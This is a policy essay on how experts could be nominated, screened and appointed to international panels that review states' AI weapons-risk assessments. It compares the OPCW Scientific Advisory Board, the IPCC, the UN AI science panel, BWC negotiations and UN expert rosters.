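# Choosing the members of international panels that review national AI weapons-risk assessments: nomination, selection and geographic balance

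## What the panel would review, and the steps that fill a seat

An AI weapons-risk assessment is a state's written judgement of how much an AI model helps someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. Governments that rely on one another's judgements may want outsiders to check them. One option is an international review panel, in which experts from several countries read the assessment, examine the evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion. As of December 2026, no standing international panel appears to do this work, though the UN Secretary-General and a group of national leaders have called for institutions that could. Any negotiation over such a body would soon turn to who sits on it and who picks them.

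### What a reviewer would judge

No treaty prescribes what an assessment must contain, but a usable one has four parts, and a reviewer can find fault with each.

The assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, what they want to do, and what obstacles they would face without it. A lone chemistry graduate, a well-funded terrorist group and a hostile intelligence service need different kinds of help. The risk also depends on whether the attacker uses the AI model through the company's website, with the safeguards running, or has stolen a copy and removed them. The reviewer asks whether the state has left out an attacker it should have considered.

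The reviewer next examines the tests. Testers may put expert-written questions to the model or let it act on its own in a simulated computer network. They may also run a trial in which one group attempts a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with the model's help, while another attempts it with only the internet. The reviewer checks whether the tests match the threat and whether the testers tried hard enough, since a model that fails after an afternoon of prompting may succeed for an attacker who spends a month on it.

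Results can mislead even when every number is right. Suppose a state reports a trial in which 12 of 30 volunteers using the model finish the task, compared with 9 of 30 working without it. The gap is ten percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 14 points to plus 34. An official could truthfully write that the trial found no significant difference, even though the results are also consistent with a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success.

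The last part is the inference from results to risk, which would probably cause most of the serious disagreement. Reviewers might disagree about whether success at a stand-in task predicts success with a real pathogen, or whether test results for the spring version still hold for the version on sale in autumn. How likely an attack can be while still counting as "low risk" is partly a question of values, and a reviewer should point out where officials have presented such a choice as a finding.

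Weapons specialists and intelligence analysts can judge a threat model, machine-learning engineers can judge the tests, and statisticians can judge the results. Few people can do all of this, so the panel needs a mix of specialists. Much of the material would also be secret, because a good threat model lists the obstacles an attacker has to overcome.

National assessments of this kind may become more regular. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI models, modelled on the US Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would verify the developers' safeguards. Those examiners would check companies, whereas an international panel would check the state's own judgement.

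### The calls of 2026

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but no American or Chinese leader had signed when the call came out on 21 September.

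On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. It would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted states to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he took the idea to the Security Council, where he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

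All this makes a review panel conceivable, but not much more. "Independent oversight" could mean an inspectorate under a treaty, a network of national institutes, or a committee that meets twice a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to promote the proposal. The United States is also hostile to the general idea. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A panel could review assessments without controlling anything, but American officials may not accept that distinction.

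### Three kinds of expert body

People use the word "panel" for bodies that do quite different jobs, and the differences matter for who should sit on them.

A scientific advisory board answers questions for the organisation it serves. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. OPCW's *The Scientific Advisory Board*, quoting the Convention, says the board enables the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, to "render specialized advice" to member states. The board has covered subjects such as riot control agents and new approaches to verification.

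Other bodies summarise research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to assess the thousands of papers published on climate each year and set out what is known. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, has a similar job. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes it as a 40-member body that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain, and that sets no rules. Such a panel could write about AI misuse in general, but reviewing one government's weapons-risk assessment is a different task.

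Expert teams already review the greenhouse gas inventories that governments submit under the UN climate convention. For AI, a review team would be a few people assigned to one state's weapons-risk assessment. They would come from the panel itself or from a roster, a standing list of approved experts.

Disputes over membership would be sharpest for such a team, because its finding would be about a named government. An overstatement in a climate chapter embarrasses no particular country, but a report that a state has understated how much its leading company's model helps bomb-makers would immediately create a problem for both the state and the company. Each member would also have more influence on a team of five than on a panel of 40, and the other four may not have the expertise to tell when a colleague is wrong.

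Access to information also complicates selection. IPCC authors work mostly from published papers, but reviewers of a weapons-risk assessment might need to see unpublished test questions, the weaknesses that testers found, and perhaps intelligence about would-be attackers. A government would hesitate to show any of that to a citizen of a rival state, and the rival would suspect a reviewer from the government's own country of being too lenient.

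The UN panel on AI does not examine any country's file, yet an American official objected to it, citing concern about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, Inquirer Plus reported. The objection would probably be at least as strong for a team with access to American test results.

### From eligibility to removal

Filling a seat can take eight steps. Someone sets the eligibility rules, such as a required qualification or a nationality cap, which limits how many members may hold the same nationality. Nomination puts a name forward but gives no right to a seat. Screening removes candidates who lack the qualifications or have a conflict of interest. Selection is the choice among the nominees, and appointment formally gives a person the seat. If the body handles cases, someone must assign members to each one. A state may have a right of objection, which lets it refuse a named person for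 work that concerns it. Finally, someone needs the power to remove a member who breaks the rules or can no longer serve.

Existing bodies assign these steps to different people. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) invited each member state to name up to two candidates and left the appointments to the Director-General. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a Bureau elected by member governments chooses among them. The UN panel on AI began with an open call, under which anyone qualified may apply without a government's endorsement. UNESCO, the UN's digital technologies office and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) then reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

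| Step | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | IPCC report authors | United Nations scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Member states, through the board's terms of reference; only their citizens may serve | Member governments, through the IPCC's procedures | General Assembly; at most two members of any nationality |
| Nomination | Member states | Governments and observer organisations | Anyone qualified, through an open call; states may also nominate |
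| Screening | Secretariat, by an internal process | IPCC, including a conflict-of-interest review | ITU, the UN digital technologies office and UNESCO |
| Selection | Director-General, consulting member states | Bureau | Secretary-General, who recommends 40 names |
| Appointment | Director-General | IPCC, on the Bureau's selection | General Assembly, by vote |
| Assignment to a case | No state files to assign | Authors work on chapters, not state files | No state files to assign |
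| Objection | No case to object to; states have their say in consultations | No case to object to | No case to object to; states can vote against the list |
| Removal or end of service | Director-General replaces members who cannot serve | Service ends with the report | Three-year term |

State nomination and an open call are ways of gathering names. Appointment comes later and can follow either, so a proposal for an open call does not settle who should appoint the members. The OPCW combines state nomination with appointment by the head of its secretariat. The UN combined an open call with appointment by a vote of states, and also let governments nominate candidates. A June 2025 draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) already paired a "criteria-based open call" with "due consideration" for states' nominees.

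For its latest round of reports, the IPCC had 3,771 nominees, and its Bureau selected 664, about one in six. The UN panel drew more than 2,600 applications for 40 seats, or about one in 65. The General Assembly then received a list of 40 names and approved it by 117 votes to two, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported. Officials had done nearly all of the choosing before states voted. The formal right to appoint may therefore carry little power compared with control of screening. This makes the American complaint about transparency easier to understand, whatever its motive.

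The lower rows of the table contain few precedents because none of these bodies examines a single state's file, but those rows would matter most for a review team. A government that tolerates a rival's scientist on the panel may still refuse to let that scientist read the government's own assessment. Removal is just as delicate, because a state that can dismiss a reviewer during its own review has something close to a veto over the finding. Yet a reviewer who leaks test questions would stay on the team if nobody had the power to remove them.

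### Two senses of legitimacy

Designers of such a panel will want it to be legitimate, a word with two easily confused meanings. A panel is legitimate in the first sense if states accept it in practice, which means that governments hand over their assessments, let the reviewers work, and take findings seriously even when they dislike them. It is legitimate in the second sense if it deserves to be accepted, for example because its members are competent and independent and the people who chose them followed fair and public rules.

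If each great power filled its share of the seats with loyal officials, all of them might accept the panel, but it would not deserve trust. A fairly chosen panel of the best people would deserve more trust, but it might not get access to anything.

The American objections to the UN panel on AI mix the two. The complaint about a "nontransparent" choice concerns the panel's justified claim, and the UN could partly answer it by publishing more about the screening. But Inquirer Plus reports that the same official also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Better selection could ease the worry about influence, but it would not satisfy a government that wants no international body in this field at all.

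Votes are only a rough measure of whether states accept a panel. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The draft also dealt with support for the UN panel. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Given these objections, the 57 votes against the draft should not be counted as 57 rejections of the panel.

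In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that governments need scientific assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Institutions that fail to balance these needs, he says, lose their authority. Oweke is discussing science panels, and a review team would have less room to compromise. A finding softened to suit the state under review is useless as a check, but a team that the state refuses to admit has no assessment to review.

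## Nomination by states

In state nomination, a government formally proposes a person for an international body. Who acts next determines how close the nominee is to a seat, and states' arrangements for this step take three forms.

A state may fill its own seat by naming one person, who then becomes the member. It may instead put names on a roster, from which a secretariat or a UN official later picks people for a particular job. The government then controls who is eligible but does not make the final choice. The OPCW's call for nominations works in a similar way. A state may also endorse someone who has applied on their own initiative, which gives it a veto over volunteers.

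Official documents tend to call all three arrangements "nomination", so a government that asks for state nomination to an AI review panel could mean any of them. It would have far more control under the arrangement that let it fill its own seat.

### A seat for each government

The closest example in subject matter is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. Each country invited to the summit may nominate one member, as may the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists 29 states that nominated a member.

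Governments have interpreted "expert" broadly. The UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report* lists 30 states, 28 of which had named someone. Going by job titles, at least half of those 28 people worked for a government body. Kenya named a deputy director from its information ministry, and the United States named a deputy general counsel from the Department of Commerce. Brazil, China and India named professors, and Japan named a Sony executive. A government lawyer may have useful comments on a survey of research, but would probably struggle to judge whether a bioweapons-risk trial had enough volunteers.

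The panel can tolerate weak nominees because its members give only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team had full discretion over the content. A weak nominee wastes a seat on the panel but does not damage the text, whereas the same person on a review team of five would write a fifth of the finding.

The seats are also limited to countries that the British government invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, however good the scientists in other countries are. Only three of the 29 states are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

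### Rosters

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism investigates alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. It has no standing team of inspectors, so it depends on people and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the roster. According to its newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), in July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, who would carry out an investigation, along with 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories.

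Every year UNODA asks all UN member states for new or updated nominations and tells them which specialities would be most welcome. States can reply at any time. UNODA also contacts everyone on the roster once a year to find out who responds and who is available, and a government can ask for the results for its own nominees. In April 2026 UNODA asked the experts on the roster to update their qualifications and experience. Without this upkeep a roster soon becomes outdated. An AI roster would need it even more, because someone who tested models expertly in 2024 may know little about testing the current ones.

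Fewer people on the roster are also ready to serve than its total suggests. UNODA's basic training course in Johannesburg in July 2026 trained 16 experts from 11 countries and was the seventh such course since 2022. If all seven were about that size, they trained roughly 110 people, or one in six of those on the roster. Some of the others will have trained elsewhere, but a new AI roster would have no such reserve of trained people. The courses also depend on donors, including Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, which helped pay for the one in Johannesburg.

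Asking every state for names has not produced a geographically balanced roster. In the newsletter's January issue, UNODA described Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, and Asia-Pacific as underrepresented and planned workshops there to encourage nominations. According to the same issue, the US State Department supported workshops on the Mechanism in September and December 2025. So the United States is willing to help a UN body that relies on state-nominated investigators, even while it resists UN oversight of AI. But the Mechanism investigates the use of banned weapons, usually not by the United States, whereas an AI review panel would often want to see American companies' test results.

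The UN climate convention combines endorsement with a roster. According to UNFCCC's *Roster of Experts*, an expert submits a profile through an online portal. The national focal point, the official who handles the convention for that country, then approves or rejects it. Approved experts can review other countries' greenhouse gas inventories and progress reports. The secretariat chooses each review team under guidelines that states have agreed. It pairs a lead reviewer from a developed country with one from a developing country and excludes nationals of the state under review.

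That last rule would suit an AI panel well. A government can decide whether its citizens review other countries, but none of them can serve on the team that reviews it.

### Open to every state, or limited to a few?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent years arguing about how widely to spread the seats on an expert body. The convention has no organisation to verify compliance and no standing body of scientific advisers. Since 2022, a working group of its member states has been negotiating, among other things, a mechanism to advise them on new science.

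Giving every state a seat excludes no one, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has nearly 190 members, and a group of that size cannot easily draft a technical report. A small committee can draft one, but most states would have no expert on it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) therefore proposes both. Each state could name one expert to a Review Group. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 members, also nominated by states, would use the Review Group's work to prepare findings and recommendations. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this hybrid as a way to balance inclusivity with substantive technical work.

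A state fills its own seat in the Review Group but only proposes names for the Reporting Committee. The Review Conference, a meeting of all member states held every five years, appoints the committee's 25 members after consultations. They would serve in a personal capacity, speaking as individuals and taking no instructions from a government.

In February 2026, delegates discussed how to fill vacancies. The options included letting a state replace its own expert and letting the mechanism's chair choose the replacement. Many delegations preferred the chair, because replacement by the state had "overtones of the experts being the representatives of governments", according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). This concern was reasonable, because a government that can replace its expert mid-term could use that power to instruct the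 expert, even if the rules say experts serve in a personal capacity. In August, the delegates agreed on a compromise in which member states meet informally to choose the replacement together.

By then the dispute over open or limited membership had largely become a dispute about reporting. On 18 August, Iran proposed that the small committee submit its main report to the Review Group, which would consider it and then send its own advice to the Review Conference, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. The next day, a small group of delegations partly accepted this proposal. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports an agreed text under which the Review Group would report to states every year and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

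Giving every state its own expert may do little harm in an advisory body, but it would be a serious flaw in a panel that reviews weapons-risk assessments. If a team's finding had to pass through a body like that, the state under review would have its own expert among those considering it. If the body also worked by consensus, that one expert could hold up the finding. Delegates in Geneva have still not settled how far consensus should apply to the science mechanism.

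Delegations have not settled geography either. Niger wanted the text to require membership "reflecting equitable geographical representation", because the proposed wording required only a best effort. Many delegations, including South Africa, Panama, Algeria and Thailand, supported Niger's call for "representation". Only the United States refused to join a consensus. It asked to delete all the bracketed words, which covered gender as well as geography, so its refusal cannot be attributed to geography alone. At the final meeting of the August session, Uganda's delegate said that the country has many disease outbreaks and that it would be shocking for others to discuss them without Ugandan representation, according to the United Nations transcript.

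When the session closed on 21 August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally. Even the formally agreed parts bind nobody until states accept the whole report, and a single state can still block it by objecting strongly enough to one paragraph. The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Review Conference follows in 2027.

### The argument for letting states nominate

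The case for state nomination to an AI review panel rests on three premises. Each of them is partly true.

One argument for nomination by states is that they employ the experts with security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material. People who understand how a terrorist might make a pathogen, or how a hostile intelligence service might attack a power grid, often work in military laboratories and spy agencies. They cannot put their best work on a public application form, and many would need their employer's permission to apply at all. The biological weapons negotiators allowed for this in their 2025 draft, which lists defence and military organisations among the places committee members could come from.

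But many states have nobody to nominate. At the August talks in Geneva, the chair said that 33 experts from developing countries were attending through a sponsorship programme, and CBW Events noted that some delegations had just one person available most of the time. A government that struggles to staff a week of meetings is unlikely to have a specialist in AI-assisted bioweapons available to nominate. A seat can also be empty when a state has suitable experts. Australia has plenty of AI researchers but had not named anyone to the AI Safety Report panel by July 2025, and it later sent Liming Zhu of the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

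A security clearance is also generally valid only for the secrets of the state that granted it. A French official cleared for French secrets has no right to see American ones, so the state under review would have to decide on access anyway. Even where an expert needs a government's permission to serve, the government need not choose the expert. A secretariat could choose someone and ask the government to release them.

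The second premise, that states will share files only with people they trust, is surely right, but it supports the case for nomination less than it seems to. A government trusts its own nominee, but most of the people reading its files would be other governments' nominees. Nomination can, however, make the nominating government a guarantor. If Brazil nominates a reviewer who leaks India's test questions, India can complain to Brazil's government, so Brazil has reason to vet its nominees carefully. Someone who applied through an open call can offer only their own reputation. A government's guarantee may be worth a lot between states that are friendly or want to stay on good terms, but a guarantee from a rival might make matters worse.

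Relying on this kind of trust also keeps critics out. A ministry would be very unlikely to nominate a biologist who has publicly accused it of playing down what AI models can do, even though that biologist might be an excellent reviewer. Under the climate convention's procedure, a focal point can reject an applicant, and the only other way onto the roster is through an intergovernmental organisation. The IPCC is less restrictive because observer organisations can also nominate authors, which gave American scientists another way in when their government halted its own nominations.

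An AI panel could copy that second route by letting scientific academies nominate members. But academies cannot grant security clearances, so the critic might win a seat and still not be allowed to see the most important files.

The third premise is that governments heed findings they had a part in. A minister may find it harder to dismiss a report if the ministry's own adviser worked on it, and the adviser can explain it to officials in terms they understand. The AI Safety Report panel was set up partly for this reason, and its members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

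However, the evidence is thin. The United States had a nominee on that panel in July 2025 but was not on the list of nominating countries in February 2026, so having a seat did not keep it involved. China was still on the list, but that is little evidence that Chinese officials changed anything because of the report. The premise may still hold for smaller states, which have fewer other sources of advice.

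Participation is also less useful when governments hand out seats as favours. A minister can use a nomination to reward an ally or to give a senior official trips to Geneva. This would be a problem even if every nominee were impartial, because a reviewer who cannot interpret a confidence interval is no use to the panel. How far nominees favour the governments that sent them is a separate, empirical question.

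Selection criteria work only if someone can reject a nominee. The 2025 biological weapons draft sets criteria for its small committee, including publications and international experience, and lets the Review Conference choose among the nominees. For the open Review Group, the only criterion is that each expert know a relevant field, and nominees become members without further selection. An AI panel would have the same weakness if states filled their own seats.

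### When the only experts wrote the assessment

A state may have no domestic candidate who both understands weapons and did not work on its own weapons-risk assessment. For example, a mid-sized state might have nine people who can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen, all of whom work at the national AI security institute and helped to write or check the assessment. Its universities might have good machine-learning researchers, but none who know anything about weapons.

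If the state fills its own seat, one of the nine joins the panel. When the state's assessment comes up for review, that person must either step aside or judge their colleagues' work, and probably their own. Stepping aside is clearly better. The team loses the member who knows the assessment best, but it can get most of that knowledge by interviewing the nine as witnesses. They could explain the tests and point out factual errors in a draft without having a say in the conclusion.

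A roster handles this case better, because the secretariat can keep all nine experts off the team reviewing their own country and still use them on other teams. But if their institute habitually makes a mistake, such as treating a small trial with no significant result as proof of safety, they may accept the same mistake in another country's assessment. They may also be lenient towards a country whose experts will later review theirs. The secretariat can reduce the risk of leniency by refusing to arrange direct swaps, but it can do little about shared mistakes except mix people from different institutes on each team.

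Requiring a state to endorse applicants creates another problem. Suppose the institute that wrote a country's assessment is also the focal point that endorses applicants, and a citizen working at a laboratory abroad applies to join the panel. The institute could then reject the one expert from its own country who might criticise the assessment. Another body, perhaps the science ministry or a national academy, should decide on endorsements.

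A ban on anyone from an institute that writes assessments would be simpler, but it would most affect states with few experts, which are the most likely to have gathered them in a single office. The panel would also lose nine capable reviewers of other countries' work. Another option is for the state to nominate a foreigner. The 2025 biological weapons draft seems to allow this for the Reporting Committee, since it requires members to be citizens of a state that has joined the convention, but not of the state that nominates them.

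However experts are nominated, the panel has to know what part each nominee played in writing the assessment. In August the Geneva delegates discussed whether a nominating state should be considered at fault when its expert fails to declare a conflict of interest, but left the question open. For these panels the state should be considered at fault, since its government has the list of authors and can check it in minutes. A panel could refuse any nomination that arrives without a signed statement of the nominee's part in the assessment. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has sat on advisory committees, argues that experts already take such declarations seriously because they could lose future roles and funding over a false one. That is a good reason to trust an academic whose career depends on outside reputation, but a weaker reason to trust an official whose next promotion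 depends on the institute under review.

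## Appointment by the head of a secretariat: the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board

Governments only propose candidates for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and one official, the Director-General, decides who gets a seat.

### How the Board gets its members

The OPCW asks states for nominations when some members' terms are about to end. In January 2024 it told states that the members from Austria, Chile, Iran and Nigeria would leave at the end of the year, and gave them until 31 August to propose successors. It asked any state nominating two people to include a woman. Every nomination needed the endorsement of the state's delegation in The Hague or of its National Authority, the office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention nationally. Nominees also had to write up to 500 words on what they would contribute. For the four open seats, the call listed nine fields in which the Board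 particularly wanted people, including AI, biotoxins and forensic science.

The Director-General appoints the members after "an internal selection process", which the call does not describe further. The Convention also requires the Director-General to consult member states. The terms of reference in OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) require these consultations to take account of the need for a wide range of scientific fields and to result in a fair distribution of seats among the regions. The terms do not define consultation, give any state a veto over a nominee, or require the Director-General to explain why a nominee was not chosen.

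The Director-General considers a nominee's publications, professional record, distinctions and international experience, and should prefer people who know both the science and how the Convention works in practice. Members serve for three years and may serve a second consecutive term. The terms of reference do not cap the number of members from one state, so a Director-General could appoint more than one. However, the 25 members came from 25 different states in 2017, according to OPCW (2017), and did so again in January 2025.

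Members serve in a personal capacity, but many work for governments. According to the OPCW's biographies of the members in January 2025, at least nine of the 25 worked for armed forces, defence ministries or military research bodies. Malaysia's member was undersecretary of its National Authority, the same kind of office that endorses nominees. The OPCW wants these people because they know a great deal about chemical weapons, but their governments still pay their salaries and decide on their promotions, despite the rule that they speak for themselves.

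The Director-General can appoint only people whom governments have nominated, and the amount of discretion this leaves depends on how many they nominate. A call in 2002 produced 23 nominees from 16 states, and the Director-General appointed six of them (OPCW, 2004). That is fewer than four candidates per seat, compared with about 65 for the UN's AI panel. Some specialities may have had only one or two plausible candidates.

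States took a long time to grant even this limited discretion. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* traces the Board to a French proposal of 1987. Negotiators kept the treaty text vague about how the Director-General and member states would divide responsibility for the Board, so that everyone could sign. A preparatory commission then discussed the Board's terms of reference from 1993 to 1997 without reaching agreement. Once the Convention took effect in April 1997, states had to set up the Board, and they agreed on the terms by December. Iran, Pakistan and Russia had not ratified in time and missed at least part of those discussions.

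The founders of an AI panel could likewise commit to it in the founding text and set a deadline for settling the details. This would work only if the states that matter, including the United States, accepted that text.

### The working group on AI

The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups and has more freedom in choosing their members. Experts may come from states' lists, but the Board or any of its members can also suggest people, so a candidate does not need a government's backing. In July 2024 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, announced a working group on AI. It ran throughout 2025 and published its report in March 2026.

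This group is probably the closest existing example of an international body examining AI in light of a weapons treaty. Its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations, including monitoring automated laboratories and listing signs that someone is misusing AI to make toxic chemicals. But the group surveyed a technology and did not have to tell any government that its assessment was wrong.

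Only three of the group's 15 members sat on the Board during the group's mandate. A fourth, the Austrian colonel Günter Povoden, had left the Board the day before the mandate began. The Board needed outside help, since the biographies of only two of its 25 members in January 2025 mention AI. Seats on the Board open a few at a time, and governments tend to nominate the chemical weapons specialists they already employ. An AI review panel that relied on state nomination alone could also lack experts in whatever speciality becomes important next.

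The freer procedure also allowed people from AI companies to join, including Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the subgroup on chemical synthesis and gave colleagues an overview of the main language models, including Google's. Such involvement does little harm in a general survey, which benefits from people who know the products, but the same person could not credibly help review a state's assessment of a Google model.

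Under the group's terms of reference, members were to have expertise in AI, "especially in the context of the chemical sciences". Experience in robotics, AI ethics or the workings of the Convention was also welcome. The terms mentioned geography only once, in providing for guest speakers from "all geographical regions". The Board's rule about a fair distribution of seats does not apply to working groups, and the group's membership looks quite different from the Board's.

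| Regional group | Scientific Advisory Board, January 2025, by nationality | Working group on AI, by place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 8 | 9 |
| Asia-Pacific | 7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

The Western group, which includes the United States and Canada, had 32% of the Board's seats and 60% of the working group's. The two columns use different measures, but the Western group would still have eight Board seats if members were counted by place of work. Counting by citizenship might make the working group look less Western. According to the report, the working group's members represented 14 states but worked in only 12 countries, so at least two must have represented a state other than the one where they worked.

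AI chemists may be concentrated in Western universities and companies, or the OPCW may not have looked hard elsewhere because no rule required it to. One case suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. Bartosz Grzybowski, the Board's Polish member, develops AI systems that plan chemical syntheses. He spoke to the working group as a guest but was not a member of it, though he may have been too busy to join. The guest speakers came from all five regions, but the group's members write the recommendations.

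### Western money and a meeting in Shanghai

Experts from American and Chinese institutions worked on the group's report about AI and chemical weapons, and both governments supported the work. The United States and the European Union helped to pay for it. China hosted one of the group's three full meetings, in June 2025, at a Shanghai centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies. The members included Molly Strausbaugh of CAS, an American chemical information organisation, and Tongning Wu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting.

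The Shanghai meeting included some national promotion as well as chemistry. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025), Wu opened it by describing China's AI industry, regulations and action plan, and said that Chinese models were making progress on a par with the best foreign ones. In October Shampaine, the American ambassador to the OPCW, thanked the secretariat for this summary and praised the group's guest speakers, but in *Emerging Technology* also cautioned against using technical forums "to advance political messages or initiatives".

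The ambassador named no country and may have meant another event. China and the OPCW had held a separate AI workshop in Shanghai the week before. At the same October session, Uganda's ambassador spoke for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states. *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (Blaak Sow, 2025) praised the workshop as in the spirit of China's own AI governance initiative. In either case, a host country can easily turn a technical meeting into a showcase. An AI review panel could avoid much of this by meeting at its own headquarters.

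Governments received the final report politely in March 2026. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) welcomed it and asked that the OPCW's work on AI remain open to all member states. *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (Korczynski, 2026) added Germany's support for a new AI adviser post. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026) commended the Director-General's forward-looking approach to AI. India (2026) was cooler, only taking note of the recommendations and saying that states should examine them together.

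None of these four governments and blocs complained on that occasion about who had sat on the group. That is mildly encouraging, but the group had given them little reason to complain. According to the slides in OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it left "political considerations" to the Director-General and member states, which a review team could not do as easily.

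### The case for a single appointer

A single appointer can act quickly. The OPCW took less than six months from announcing its AI group to starting the group's mandate, and 20 months from the announcement to a published report. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have been negotiating a science mechanism since 2022 and still do not have one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the OPCW's members had their own long argument in the 1990s. Since settling it, however, they have not had to renegotiate the appointment rules for each working group. OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* lists reports from earlier groups on verification, biotoxins and the convergence of chemistry and biology. An AI panel would need this flexibility even more, because the methods for testing models change every few months.

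An official who sees all the names together can also choose people whose expertise is complementary, which governments choosing separately cannot do. Suppose a review team needs one specialist in each of five fields, and five states each send one person. If every nominee is equally likely to come from any of the fields, the chance that the team covers all five is 5!/5⁵, or just under 4%. If an official instead has 25 such nominees to choose from, the chance that the list includes every field is about 98%, in which case the official can take one person from each. Real governments do not choose at random, and five of them could coordinate, but they would have to negotiate over which of them give up their preferred candidates.

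The same reasoning applies to regions, employers and experience, but each extra requirement narrows the appointer's choice. An official filling six seats from 23 candidates may be able to balance fields or regions, but probably not both.

When one official appoints a panel, states know whom to blame if it turns out to be lopsided or incompetent, whereas a committee can spread the blame among its members. This argument from accountability is weaker than it first appears, because states can know who chose the members without knowing why. The rules of procedure in OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) require the Director-General to give the Board written reasons for dismissing a member, but not for passing over a nominee. For a review panel, the appointer should have to explain both decisions.

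### What can go wrong with one official

If one person chooses the panel, its reputation depends heavily on that person's. When states were preparing to replace Arias, the UK government's *Statement to the 108th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* described the Director-General as "critical to the success of this organisation". The Director-General runs an established organisation with its own inspectors and decades of practice. The first head of an AI secretariat would have none of this, and every early appointment would test their impartiality.

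Large states can also pressure the appointer. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, about a year into a second term. Member states voted for dismissal by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, and a tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The dispute was not about seats on the Board, but any official who must choose between a powerful government's nominee and a better one would know what had happened to Bustani. A fixed term that states cannot cut short without proof of misconduct would help. A ban on second terms would also help, because an appointer who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the states that decide it.

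Funding can also put pressure on appointments, though less visibly. The OPCW's regular budget pays for travel to the Board's annual meeting, but the 2004 decision requires any other Board meetings to take place "at no cost to the OPCW". Extra work therefore depends on donors. There is no evidence that the European Union or the United States influenced who joined the AI group, and with members from China, Mexico, Morocco and South Africa, it does not appear to be dominated by donor countries. But an official who has to raise the money for a review could be reluctant to appoint someone the main donor dislikes. States could remove this concern by paying for reviews from the regular budget.

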